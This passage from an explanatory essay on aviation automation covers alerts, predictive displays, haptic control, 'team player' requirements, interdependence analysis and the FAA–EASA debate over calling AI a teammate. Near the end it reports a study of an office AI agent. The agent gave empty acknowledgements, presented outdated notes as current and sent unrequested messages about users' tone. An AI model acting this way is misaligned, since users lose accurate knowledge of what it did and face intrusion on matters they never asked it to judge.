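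Other results are mixed. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that likelihood information helped people respond to true signals rather than false ones, especially when they were busy. But Colcombe found, in four dissertation experiments on alerts about nearby air traffic, that more false alarms made people worse at tracking and at remembering information, and that likelihood alerts did not make up for this.

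The rarity of real faults is also a problem on a flight deck. Suppose one flight in 10,000 develops a certain fault, and a detector catches 95% of these faults but also raises an alert on 1% of healthy flights. Over a million flights, it would raise 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose the alerts with stronger evidence are shown in red and the rest in amber, and the red ones include 80 of the true alerts and 1,000 of the false ones. Then only about one red alert in 14 is real, and one amber alert in 600. The students' red alerts were 88% reliable largely because almost a third of the containers were faulty. However, pilots can usually check an alert against other instruments, which the students couldn't do. If a check takes ten seconds, a red alert with a one-in-14 chance of being right is well worth having.

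### Showing what comes next

None of these signals suits an unnoticed mode change like the one at Bangalore. For such cases, Woods and Sarter wanted displays that highlight events and changes (transition-oriented), show what should happen next and when (future-oriented), and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate numbers (pattern-based).

Suppose an aircraft is five nautical miles from the runway and 1,600 feet above it, which suits a standard three-degree approach. At 150 knots, it will cover the distance in two minutes, so it should descend at 800 feet a minute. Now suppose the automation switches to a mode that descends at 1,600 feet a minute. The mode annunciator would show a new abbreviation, and another instrument would show the descent rate. A pilot would have to notice both and do some arithmetic to realize that the aircraft will reach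 the ground in one minute, halfway to the runway.

A display with the three properties could show the approach from the side. A solid line would run from the aircraft to the runway, and a dashed line would show where the current mode is taking the aircraft. When the mode changed, the dashed line would swing down to meet the ground two and a half miles short of the runway. A label would mark where the change happened and name the mode and the action or rule that triggered it. The pilot would see the result without having to remember what the mode does with the engines. Somebody glancing at the display for another reason could also notice the gap between the lines, which would meet Woods and Sarter's test of observability.

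The moving map already does much of this for the horizontal route. The vertical equivalent is harder because, as Woods and Sarter put it, the problem is four-dimensional. The automation can follow a route over the ground whatever the wind, but the vertical path also depends on speed, time and wind. An aircraft descending from 30,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes 15 minutes and covers 90 nautical miles at a ground speed of 360 knots. With an extra 60 knots of tailwind, it covers 105. A change in wind alone can therefore make a path predicted a few minutes ago wrong by 15 miles.

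During the descent, the automation may also switch between holding a path and holding a speed, as pilots of the 737-300 found. A vertical display would have to anticipate these changes or indicate that its prediction holds only until the next one. Some later airliners, such as the A380 and Boeing 787, draw a vertical profile below the map. How much this helps a surprised pilot depends on whether it shows the planned path or what the active mode will do.

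A display of intentions also reflects any errors in the data. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had a map that showed the ship on course, and a line projecting that course forward would have looked just as reassuring.

### Communicating through the controls

Pilots can also learn what the automation is doing from the controls themselves. On older airliners, the autothrottle adjusted thrust by moving the pilots' levers, so pilots with a hand on the levers felt every change. Airbus explains that the levers had to move because their angle determined the thrust. On newer engines, a computer controls the thrust without needing to move the levers, so Airbus considers the motors that moved them unnecessary. It instead gives pilots visual cues, including the commanded and actual thrust and an arrow showing where the speed is heading.

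Norman blamed this reasoning for silent machines. The levers moved because the control system required it, and they stopped moving when it no longer did, although pilots had been getting information from them. Sarter and Woods's A320 simulations could not isolate the effect of this change on pilots. One argument for fixed levers is that moving parts can stick. On the Sriwijaya flight, a lever that failed to move back led to the uneven thrust.

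The Airbus sidestick gives pilots less information by touch than the control wheel of a 747. When the autopilot is on, the sidestick locks in the neutral position, and a push of about 5 kg forwards or backwards, or 3.6 kg sideways, disconnects the autopilot. Airbus describes the locking as immediate tactile feedback, because a pilot who grips the stick can feel that the autopilot is engaged. But the stick feels the same whether the autopilot is using 5% of its authority or 95%.

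Haptic shared control goes further by letting a person and an automatic system apply force to the same control at the same time. For example, when a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, a motor can apply a light turning force to the steering wheel. The driver feels the direction and strength of the correction and can let the wheel turn, add to the force or resist it. The driver can overrule part of the correction without switching the system off, so haptic shared control provides both feedback and some of the directability that Woods wanted.

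If the 20-unit controller worked this way and applied one newton of force to the stick for each unit, a pilot holding the stick after 13 minutes would feel a steady pull equal to the weight of about 660 grams. At the controller's limit, the pull would equal the weight of about 2 kilograms. The transfer would be less bumpy because the pilot would take over with some feeling for the correction needed.

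However, pilots can feel a force only while touching the control, and on a long cruise their hands are usually elsewhere. A force also doesn't show why the automation is applying it. The Sriwijaya investigators thought that the crew might have misread a tilted wheel, and the crew could have misread a pull in the same way. The force must also be strong enough to notice but weak enough for the pilot to overpower. When the pilot and the automation disagree, both may push harder. At Nagoya, the pilots pushed on the column while the autopilot moved the stabiliser against them. With haptic shared control, both would act on the same control, so the pilots could feel that they were fighting the autopilot, but they would still have to know how to stop it.

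### Recognising trouble that nobody foresaw

All these methods require someone to choose in advance what the machine should measure. Norman called the general case unsolved, and Woods and Sarter asked how to tell when a machine is having trouble with a task but has not yet failed. Measuring effort works well for an autopilot holding up a heavy wing, but it doesn't reveal the problem when a machine is acting easily and confidently on a false position or in the wrong mode.

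An automatic system can catch more problems by monitoring results than by trying to anticipate causes. The missing-fuel alarm that investigators called for after Air Transat 236 would also detect a faulty gauge or a loading mistake, even if its designer had thought only of leaks. The crew would still have to find the cause. But somebody must choose which quantity to compare, and the comparison needs independent data, which the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot lacked.

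A broader approach would be to flag anything unusual. Suppose a computer monitors 1,000 quantities on every flight and flags any value seen on fewer than one flight in 1,000. On average it will raise one flag per flight, nearly always for something harmless. If it flags only values seen on fewer than one flight in 100,000, it will raise one flag every 100 flights, which is still far more often than crews meet an emergency of an unforeseen kind. The second officer in the fuel leak also reported something odd, but he knew enough about the aircraft to pick out one gauge reading that mattered.

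Software can now produce fluent sentences, which removes part of the difficulty Norman saw in 1989, but it still has to detect something worth mentioning. Woods (2025), in slides for a seminar in Norway, still asked how to design AI and software agents that collaborate with people "when disruptions arise". His examples included the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud computing service, when a failure in one layer of the infrastructure interrupted services for many users who had no connection with it.

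Even a machine with a good model of its task can miss a fault when it monitors itself. If it has one sensor and that sensor is wrong, every internal check can be consistent with the false reading. Comparing two sensors, as Boeing's redesigned MCAS does, reveals a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong.

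## What a machine must do to be a team player

Better signals address only half of the complaint about automation. A crew may see exactly what an autopilot is doing and still be unable to change it without switching it off. Woods and his colleagues wanted machines that people can observe, predict and direct in shared work, which they called team players. Between 1991 and 2004, they and others turned this loose phrase into fairly specific design requirements.

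### From fault management to the flight deck

The phrase "team players" is in the title of *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost et al., 1991), a NASA study that Woods helped to write. It examined the intelligent software that NASA was developing to manage faults in aerospace systems as they happened. Someone using such software has to decide, while a fault is spreading, whether to believe the diagnosis and what to do next. A correct diagnosis is not much help if the person can't see what it is based on.

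*Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management* (Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery, 1992) proposed treating the user as one subsystem in a larger system of people and computers. Designers would then have to list the activities and information that the people and the software need in order to coordinate, much as an engineer lists the signals that pass between two computers. This list was kept separate from the design of screens and controls. The separation matters because a screen can show only what the software keeps, so if a diagnostic program discards the explanations it has ruled out, nobody can add them to the display later. A companion guide for designers, also called *Making intelligent systems team players*, covers problems that common design practice does not solve.

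Billings, who also worked at NASA, reached similar requirements in 1991 by starting from US regulations, which make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give him or her almost unlimited authority to ensure it. Billings reasoned that pilots can't command an operation unless they are involved in it, and can't be involved unless they are informed. Because automation sometimes fails, they must also be able to monitor it. They do this by comparing what it does with what it normally does, so its normal behaviour has to be predictable.

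His remaining principles apply to both the pilots and the automation. People also fail, so the automation should monitor the pilots, and each party must know what the other intends in order to spot its mistakes. For example, descending through 5,000 feet is correct if the crew want to level off at 3,000 but a mistake if they wanted to level off at 6,000.

A machine can be told a pilot's intention or infer it. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, which was entering service as Billings wrote, inferred what the pilots were trying to do in certain phases of flight and adjusted the aircraft and engines to match the recommended procedure. This saves the pilots work, but a wrong inference produces a change that the crew didn't ask for and then have to discover.

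Two of Billings's own cases suggest that mutual monitoring also works less well in practice than in theory. Airliners have a warning that sounds if the crew try to take off with the aircraft wrongly configured, meant as a backup to the crew's own check. In a Northwest accident at Detroit and a Delta accident at Dallas, the crews apparently had not checked the configuration, and the warning did not work. Billings thought that relying on a usually dependable device might have affected how the crews behaved. Suppose a crew forgets the check once in 10,000 flights and the warning fails independently once in 1,000. Both then fail together once in 10 million flights. If crews who trust the warning forget the check ten times as often, both fail together once in a million flights, even though the warning is as reliable as before.

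By 2002 Christoffersen and Woods had reduced the demands to two, observability and directability, and insisted that designers build them in from the start. Users should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next in relation to the state of the process, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need. Observability here includes predictability, which Billings listed separately. Later guidance often lists predictability as a third demand, and *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) abbreviates the set to OPD. Like Woods and Sarter, Christoffersen and Woods thought that resourceful people often make up for uncooperative machines, so a good operating record is weak evidence that a machine is a good partner.

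### How people work together

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich, Woods and colleagues (2004) asked what people do when they cooperate well. They started from the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation and added examples from relay races, driving in traffic and high school football coaching. They call an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. By this definition, two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not engaged in joint activity. Joint activity has four requirements.

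The first requirement is the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take part and to do the work that coordination needs, including repairing misunderstandings and giving notice before leaving. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a convoy, adapted from Cohen and Levesque. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who does. Alice slows down for him and passes up a shorter but more complicated route. If a third person arranged the convoy and Bob is not sure that Alice agreed to it, he may see her turn down side streets, decide that she is lost and drive off on his own, while she circles back to look for him. The convoy then fails even though both of them drive competently. The Pan American 707 that lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic had a similar problem, because its autopilot disengaged too gently for the crew to notice.

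The partners must also be mutually predictable: each can estimate fairly well what the other will do, how long it will take and how hard it will be. Shared procedures help, and they also make silence informative. If a colleague would certainly have spoken up on seeing a fault, their silence suggests there is none. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on their position alarm in this way, but it could no longer detect the error, so its silence was not evidence that the position was correct.

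Mutual directability is the ability of each partner to change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change. Each partner must be able to give direction and respond to it.

The remaining requirement is common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the partners share. Klein and colleagues stress that partners have to keep checking and repairing it. Common ground lets people communicate briefly. A relay runner can shout "stick" without explaining about the baton. In an operating theatre case they describe, a senior anaesthetist returned to find the patient's heart beating fast, and remarked on it. The resident replied that this was better than a slow one. From that reply, the senior anaesthetist could work out that the heart rate had first dropped and that the treatment had overshot. Understanding the abbreviations on a mode annunciator requires the same kind of shared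 knowledge.

Common ground includes what the partners knew beforehand, what has happened so far and the current state of the work. Automation often does a poor job of showing what has happened so far. On Air Transat 236, a memo about the fuel transfer from the tail appeared for two minutes and then disappeared. A pilot who looked up afterwards saw no sign that the computer had just moved fuel.

### Ten challenges for a machine

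The same researchers and one more colleague turned these requirements into ten challenges for automation that works with people. The table groups the challenges and applies each one to a flight deck.

| Purpose | Challenge | A concrete demand |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the agreement | Basic Compact | Give notice before stopping a task, and continue until somebody has taken over |
| | Cost control | Keep coordination cheap, for example by accepting a change of runway in one entry instead of several |
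| Understanding the crew | Adequate models | Keep track of what the crew are trying to do and whether they are in difficulty |
| | Interpreting signals | Treat a pilot's repeated opposing inputs as disagreement |
| Being understood | Predictability | Give the same input the same effect, or show beforehand that the effect will differ |
| | Revealing status and intentions | Show targets, remaining capacity and the next action |
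| | Attention management | Hold back minor messages at busy times and bring important changes forward |
| Changing course together | Directability | Let the crew set limits while the system is running |
| | Goal negotiation | When two targets conflict, show the conflict and let the crew choose |
| | Collaborative planning | Offer a draft plan that the crew can edit, and rework the rest around their changes |

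Some of the demands for understanding the crew can be met simply, although as a group they look the most ambitious. The captain of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times, but nothing in the software treated his corrections as a sign that he disagreed. A rule that stopped the function after two opposing inputs and displayed its name would have required no model of the pilot's mind. Recognising that a pilot has paused because he is confused rather than thinking is far harder. The researchers acknowledged that few systems of the time could interpret an operator's signals with any real understanding.

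Goal negotiation can also be simple. An aircraft that loses an engine at high altitude may be unable to keep both its height and its speed. On China Airlines Flight 006, the aircraft held its height at first but lost speed. While there was still speed to spare, an autopilot that could negotiate goals would have shown that it could not meet both targets and offered a descent.

The researchers did not expect machines to enter the Basic Compact as people do. They thought some machines might eventually manage a reduced form of it, as a young child or a novice can, and hoped further research would produce restricted versions good enough for practical use.

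Engineers need something more specific than a challenge before they can build or test a system. MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* tries to supply it. The guide organises findings from a 2016 and 2017 search of the research literature under ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability, common ground and calibrated trust, which means trust that matches what the system can do. Engineers use the themes to question the people who will operate a system, and turn the answers into requirements. This makes it harder to forget a theme, but engineers can cover every theme and still choose poor requirements.

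### Where the demands conflict

An adaptive machine can be harder to predict. Suppose a crew takes three minutes to calculate a new descent by hand, while software does it in seconds but the crew needs a minute to check the result. The software saves two minutes. Now suppose it also learns each captain's habits and starts down earlier for those who prefer it. A first officer who does not know what it has learned may need four minutes to work out why the path looks odd, a minute longer than calculating the descent by hand. People also adapt to machines, but they have less reason to learn how a machine behaves if it keeps changing. Designers could let the software adapt only when somebody asks, or have it display each new habit before applying it, but both options require more signals.

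Signals also take attention, because partners have to send, notice, interpret and often acknowledge them. Suppose a system gives a crew 40 messages in the last hour of a flight, and each takes six seconds to deal with. The total is only four minutes, but if 27 of the messages come in the last ten minutes, when most of the changes happen, they take up more than a quarter of that time. The ten challenges include cost control for this reason, and the researchers wanted the machine to conform to its operators' needs instead of leaving the operators to adapt.

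Directability has a drawback too, because every additional way to redirect a system is another setting that somebody can forget or misread. Ten limits that a crew can switch on or off independently have 1,024 possible combinations, and no display can make all of them equally familiar. Adding modes is the easiest way to give pilots more control, but it can produce the surprises that the control was supposed to prevent, as it did with the flight management systems of the 1990s.

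### Redirecting the machine without taking over

Woods and Sarter point out that when a machine is observable but not directable, users may be able to say what is wrong with its solution but can influence it only by taking over by hand. They characterize this arrangement as "either you do it or I'll do it". They report that it had worked badly in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation, and with machines as different as expert systems and flight-planning algorithms.

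Suppose an all-or-nothing route planner compares 50 routes past a line of storms and picks one through a gap. The captain has just heard on the radio that the gap is closing. He can only accept a route he knows is bad, or reject it and work out the track, fuel and arrival time himself while flying towards the storms. The planner's calculations were sound and it lacked only one fact, but the captain has no way to supply that fact, so he loses the calculations as well.

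Woods and Sarter wanted users to be able to intervene at different levels of detail. At one extreme, the user controls part of the problem closely, specifying which decisions to make and in what order. The captain might fix three points on the route and let the planner fill in the rest. At the other extreme, the user makes a general correction, such as "stay south of the storms" or "arrive with two more tonnes of fuel", and the planner works out a new route. Either way, the captain contributes what he knows and keeps the benefit of the computer's speed. Woods and Sarter admit that supporting all these possibilities is difficult, because designers have to find out by repeated trial which kinds of intervention make sense to users in which situations.

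Policies, another form of intermediate control, are limits on what a machine may do by itself, which people can change while it runs without rewriting its software. A crew could set a maximum bank angle, or require the fuel computer to get approval before sending fuel to only one wing. On Air Transat 236, such a request would have shown the pilots that one wing was losing fuel faster than the other, well before the imbalance set off an advisory. The same rule would also interrupt crews whose tanks were only slightly uneven, so the limit would have to be chosen carefully.

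Making automation easier to redirect can tempt people to keep redirecting it for too long. Woods and Sarter heard about pilots who struggled to make a particular mode do what they wanted when they should have switched to a more direct one. Asked why he hadn't turned the automation off, such a pilot might say that it hadn't done what it was supposed to, so he had tried to make it. A machine that offers intermediate control therefore still needs a quick and obvious way for people to take over.

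### Designing around interdependence

Designers can use these ideas to set goals, but not to find where in a task people will need to see or redirect the machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues offer a way to do that in *Coactive Design*. They divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, what a machine can do without help, and self-directedness, what it may do without permission. In their view, earlier approaches concentrated on one or the other. Designers of supervisory control asked which tasks the machine could complete alone, while those who worked on adjustable autonomy asked how much freedom to give it at each moment. Johnson and colleagues start with interdependence, the ways each party's work depends on the others', and use it to decide what abilities to build.

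They hold that a machine in joint activity must, at a minimum, be aware of this interdependence, take it into account and be able to support it. The third requirement affects software most directly, because each ability on one side needs a matching ability on the other. If the operator needs to know a robot's status, the robot must be able to report it. If the operator can help a robot navigate, the navigation program must be able to accept outside guidance. Many planning programs take a starting point and a goal and return a finished route, so they have no way to accept such guidance, and a better screen would not fix this.

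Johnson and colleagues see Terrence Fong's collaborative control, in which a robot sends its operator questions as it navigates, as a first step towards their approach. The robot benefits from the answers but does not strictly need them. This distinction matters for automation that is nearly good enough to work alone, because designers who ask only whether the machine can do a task will leave out help that would improve its performance.

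The same research group, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), later developed a working method called interdependence analysis. The analysts break a task into steps and list the capacities that each step needs. They rate how well each party could do the step alone, from reliably to not at all, and then ask whether another party could help. Wherever help is necessary or useful, they write down what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. A much simplified analysis of a robot turning a valve might look like this:

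| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | Measures distances well, may mistake a pipe for a valve | Recognises the valve in a picture | A way for the operator to mark the valve on the robot's map |
| Plan the arm's movement | Calculates it quickly | Cannot calculate it, but can spot an obstacle | A preview of the movement, which the operator can adjust |
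| Turn the valve | Does it while the grip holds | Cannot do it, but may see the grip slipping | Live data on the grip, and a way to pause |

A designer who considered only who should do each step would probably assign the first to the operator and the other two to the robot. The design includes the preview and the pause only because the analysis also covers how the party not doing each step could help.

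IHMC used this approach in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots that the US military's research agency held between 2012 and 2015. Operators controlled the robots remotely over poor communication links, so they could not steer every joint by hand, and no robot could do all the tasks without human help. IHMC came first in the 2013 virtual round, in which every team controlled the same simulated robot. In the 2015 finals it came second of 23 teams and completed all eight tasks in a little over 50 minutes, about six minutes slower than the winner.

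These results show that people can use the method to build a robot and a control station that work very well together under pressure, but not that the method was the reason they did. The virtual round ruled out differences in hardware, but the teams still differed in programmers, operators and practice time. IHMC was also very good at controlling walking, which has little to do with teamwork. In the finals, other teams with the same type of robot finished lower, but the winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels, which made a fall less likely. Each team had only two runs, and IHMC's robot fell the day before its successful run. To test the method, researchers would need to have similar operators repeat the tasks many times using the same robot with two control stations, only one of which came from an interdependence analysis.

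Johnson and Vera (2019) extend the argument to artificial intelligence, claiming that a more intelligent system needs more collaborative skill. Woods similarly holds that observability must grow with autonomy and authority. The reason in both cases is that a more capable machine takes on more work that people cannot easily follow, while people are still expected to step in.

### One autopilot function, redesigned

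The autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 kept the wings level after an engine failed, until it ran out of corrective power. Taking that one function through the requirements gives a list of changes:

- **Basic Compact:** The autopilot gives notice well before it reaches its limit, in one of the forms already described. In a normal handover it reduces its correction over several seconds as the pilot takes up the load, instead of dropping it.
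- **Predictability:** The crew know from training what the autopilot cannot do, and the display shows how much time is left before it reaches its limit.
- **Common ground:** The autopilot receives data about the engines, so that its display can link the growing correction to the dead engine. It also keeps a record of when the correction began, for a pilot who was looking elsewhere.
- **Directability:** The pilot can lower the nose quickly by hand while the autopilot continues to control the roll.
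- **Goal negotiation:** When the aircraft can no longer keep its altitude without losing speed, the autopilot displays the conflict and offers a descent.

An interdependence analysis would add that, because only the pilot could use the rudder, the display could show how much rudder trim would relieve the autopilot. The pilot could then apply the trim and watch the autopilot's correction shrink. This would have connected the advice in the captain's training manual with what the autopilot was doing.

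These changes would have had to work early. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was banked 64 degrees, and separate control of the nose would not have saved him. Some of the changes only require comparing a number with a known limit. Others connect systems that used to be separate, so a false engine reading could now produce a false explanation of the roll. The gradual handover also has a drawback, because a pilot who disconnects an autopilot because it is malfunctioning needs it to let go at once. The designer would have to provide an immediate cut-off and a gradual release, and make sure that a frightened pilot never confuses them.

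## Whether a machine should be treated as a teammate or a tool

Designers could make all the changes just described to an autopilot without calling it a colleague. Many people who would welcome those changes object to the word "team". They doubt that machines can do what teammates do, and they worry about what users will expect of a machine they think of as a teammate.

### What people require of a teammate

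Victoria Groom, a communication researcher at Stanford University, questioned the idea of robot teammates in 2007 with Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond socially to computers. A year later, in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, Groom criticized researchers for making the robot teammate their goal without asking what a team is. According to research on human teams, teammates share a goal and a mental model of the task, put the group's needs before their own, see their dependence on each other as a good thing, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other. A team may never accept a member who falls short, or may reject them when problems arise.

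Groom thought all these conditions depend on conversation, which she described using the work of the cybernetician Gordon Pask. In a conversation, each partner works out a meaning, infers what the other means, and checks whether the two agree. A robot that stops when it hears "stop" does none of this. If the partners can't check each other's meaning, the person can't be certain that they share a goal, and so can't trust the robot in dangerous situations. Groom gave the example of a robot that has the goal of avoiding danger but enters a burning space and stays until it is destroyed. Its human partners would probably feel betrayed, because no colleague would do that.

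In an experiment with 56 people, Nass et al. (1996) found that those told that they and a computer depended on each other came to see it as a teammate. People may therefore expect teamwork from a machine long before the machine is capable of it.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the team metaphor for a different reason. He wants powerful tools under clear human control, and he rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less control. A digital camera, for instance, can set the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer is still clearly in control because they can preview the picture and change either setting. The camera also meets much of Woods's demand for observability and directability, so Shneiderman's position does not justify silent automation.

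### Team players without minds

Defenders of "team player" can reply that the phrase stands for a list of demands on a design, not a claim about minds. Groom's conditions resemble the ten challenges that Klein, Woods and their colleagues set for automation, and she took one of hers, putting the group first, from their paper. But the two lists would be checked differently. Nobody can measure whether an autopilot sees its dependence on the crew as a good thing, as Groom requires, while anyone with a simulator can measure whether it gives two minutes' notice before it runs out of corrective power.

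The researchers who proposed treating machines as teammates also conceded that people and machines are not equal partners. Billings argued that pilots should be in command, and Woods described machines as too literal-minded to notice when their model of the world is wrong. In 2004 Woods and his colleagues accepted that no automation could fully enter a Basic Compact, the agreement to coordinate that human partners make.

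This asymmetry is a reason to demand more of the machine. Either of two people can notice and correct a misunderstanding between them, but when one partner is a literal-minded machine, the person has to do nearly all of that work. The machine therefore has to make misunderstandings easy to find. Groom's doubts about robots thus support Woods's requirements, even though she rejects the role he named them after.

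The reply is weaker on why anyone needs the metaphor. The metaphor has helped designers find requirements. A designer who asks what a good colleague does before leaving the room will soon conclude that an autopilot should give notice before it disconnects, which may not occur to a designer who thinks of the autopilot as a tool. But once the requirement is written down, engineers can build and test it without the word "team", and pilots never needed the word.

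### What the regulators call it

The FAA opposes calling AI a teammate in aviation. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists "avoid personification" among seven guiding principles. Talking about an AI system as if it were a person makes it unclear who is responsible for safety, a responsibility the FAA assigns to the designer when a system takes over a human task. Pilots may also expect the system to fail as a person would, when its modes and malfunctions are quite different. The FAA therefore holds that AI can do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, the practice of making good use of everyone and everything available to a crew. The FAA also avoids writing about "trust" in AI.

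The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) extends the principle to all automation, which it calls "a tool, not a person", and advises against the words "teaming" and "assistant". It sorts automation into four categories, task by task:

- **Assistive** automation helps a pilot who is performing the task.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
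- **Alternative** automation performs the task without supervision, but perhaps not in all conditions, and the pilot performs it in the others.
- **Autonomous** automation performs the task without supervision and gives the pilot no means of performing it.

The last category shows that calling a machine a tool does not guarantee human control. The photographer stays in charge of Shneiderman's camera, but a pilot cannot step in when a function is autonomous in the FAA's sense.

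The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "human-AI teaming", which the FAA advises against. EASA introduced it in the second issue of its concept paper on AI for Level 2 systems, which take decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 3 is "advanced automation". In a proposed third issue, EASA considers Level 3 operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the sublevels, including cooperation (2A), collaboration (2B), and decisions by the AI that people can override (3A).

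EASA has begun to move this vocabulary from guidance into regulation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, which was open for comment for three months from November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal keeps "Human-AI teaming" as the name for Level 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

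The FAA and EASA disagree more about terminology than about machines. Suppose an AI system chooses and flies a descent path while a pilot monitors it and can take over. The FAA would call this supervised automation, and EASA would probably call it human-AI teaming. The FAA also asks for much of what Woods wanted: behaviour that is predictable to the pilot, fewer modes, and enough information and controls for pilots to manage conditions that the designer did not foresee.

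Still, words could affect what pilots expect, as the FAA's second reason assumes. The experiment by Nass and his colleagues gives this some support, since a few words about interdependence changed how people saw a computer. But banning the words may not achieve much. Groom cites a study of families with a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Half of them developed a social relationship with it, such as by naming it or talking to it, although it was designed only to complete a task. She attributes such responses to cues from the machine itself, such as movement and apparent decisions. A cockpit system that speaks in a warm voice and calls itself "I" will give stronger cues than a vacuum cleaner, whatever the manual calls it.

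The word "tool" can also mislead people. A hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up. A pilot who thought of the A320's automation that way would not expect it to change a knob's function, as it did at Bangalore.

### When the software can talk

Norman wanted equipment that would comment on its work as a first officer does. Software can now hold a conversation, and companies sell it as a teammate for office work. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied one such AI agent for five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent had its own account and could read the team's chats, shared documents and lists of software bugs. It could file bugs, schedule meetings and send messages without being asked. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate.

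The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams. One had told the agent to stop responding so much, and it answered "Sure", but the user had no idea what, if anything, had changed in its memory. Another said that when someone asked for help in the group chat and the agent added a reaction to the message, colleagues stayed quiet because they assumed somebody was dealing with the problem, when nobody was. The agent also quoted outdated notes as if they were current.

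A colleague who says "sure" has usually understood the request and intends to comply, and a reaction from a colleague often means that someone who will act on the message has seen it. In each case the agent gave the same kind of signal, but users could not rely on it to know what the agent had done or would do.

Fluent talk gives Norman what he wanted only if it reports the actual state of the system. His first officer's remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", is useful because he says it in response to the growing force in his arms and would not say it otherwise. A language model can write the same sentence about an autopilot that is doing nothing, or write "all normal" about one at its limit, unless its designer makes its words depend on the measured size of the autopilot's correction.

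A simulator can test whether a machine's answers match what it is doing. The controller with 20 units of authority could apply 0, 6, 12 and 18 units while a pilot asks each time how hard it is working. If the answers do not follow the correction, the conversation is worse than a plain bar with the limits marked on it, because it sounds informative. Instructions need the same test. When the machine replies "Sure" to an instruction, the user should be able to open a setting that reads, for example, "no more than three unprompted messages a day", and change it.

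If it passes such tests, conversation would let a crew put Wiener's questions to the automation directly, which a bar does not allow. The captain in the storm example could tell the route planner that the gap was closing and ask for a new route. The planner would have to use the new fact in its calculation, not just acknowledge it.

There are two good objections to giving accurate reports so much weight. The first is that people also say things that are not true, as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* did when he reported a buoy he had not seen. But his colleagues could question him, and he had to answer for it afterwards, whereas nobody can hold an agent to account for a false "Sure". The second is that an AI system's agreement, however fluent, may reflect how it was trained, as Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*

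The other objection is that a machine can report its state accurately and still be wrong. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot could accurately have announced that its data showed the ship on course. The announcement would have helped only if it had included the source of the data, as in "on course by dead reckoning, with no satellite position for ten hours". A talking system should therefore report the basis for its conclusions, which again requires a connection between the words and the equipment. Here, the manufacturer would first have had to program the autopilot to read the mark that the receiver put on invalid data.

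### Where the two sides would build differently

Qadri and colleagues think the choice between tool and teammate is too simple. With an ordinary tool, a person starts the action and answers for the result, but the agent they discuss started actions itself. A teammate cares about their reputation and can feel shame, but the agent could do neither. They propose calling such agents non-human organisational actors. That term may help a company decide who is responsible for an agent, but it does not help a designer decide what to build.

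Both sides would show the machine's state and limits, and make it easy to stop. They would be more likely to differ on these choices:

| Design choice | A tool under human control | A machine as team player |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Acts on request, or within limits that somebody set beforehand | Speaks up or acts unasked when it finds something relevant |
| Watching people | Collects only what the task needs | Checks people's actions and points out mistakes |
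| Disagreement | Shows the conflict and carries out the instruction | Proposes an alternative and may ask for confirmation first |
| Adaptation | Behaves the same way until somebody changes a setting | Learns the habits of the people it works with |

Initiative produced both the best and the worst results in the study of the office agent. The agent found a software bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. It also distracted many developers from their work one morning by filling a shared document with comments that mistook successive versions for contradictions. Whether initiative is worthwhile depends on how much attention it takes. Suppose an agent makes 30 unprompted comments a week in a team of eight, and one of them saves three hours of work. If everyone spends half a minute on each comment, the team spends two hours and gains one overall. At two minutes each, the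 team spends eight hours and loses five overall.

Billings wanted automation to monitor pilots. The office agent went further and sent people private messages about their tone, including one about a sarcastic joke. One user felt a need to be positive all the time as a result, and another suspected that the team was using the chat less. A warning that an aircraft is not configured for take-off is much easier to accept because it concerns a single act with a clear standard. Designers could build that kind of monitoring without the coaching, whether they see the machine as a teammate or a tool.

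Users of the office agent were divided over whether it should disagree with them. One wanted it to challenge people as a good project manager would, while others disliked taking direction from it. The FAA warns that pilots cannot reason or negotiate with a system as they can with a person. But both sides would be suited by goal negotiation in the modest sense used by Woods and his colleagues, in which the crew choose between conflicting targets. The real dispute is over a machine that persists after a person has overruled it. The 737 MAX's software did this without identifying itself, which neither side would defend.

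For aircraft, the FAA has largely settled the question of adaptation for now. Its roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. FAA engineers can assess each version of a learned system but not of a learning one, which the agency regards as a subject for research. An autopilot that gradually adjusted itself to each captain would be learning AI.

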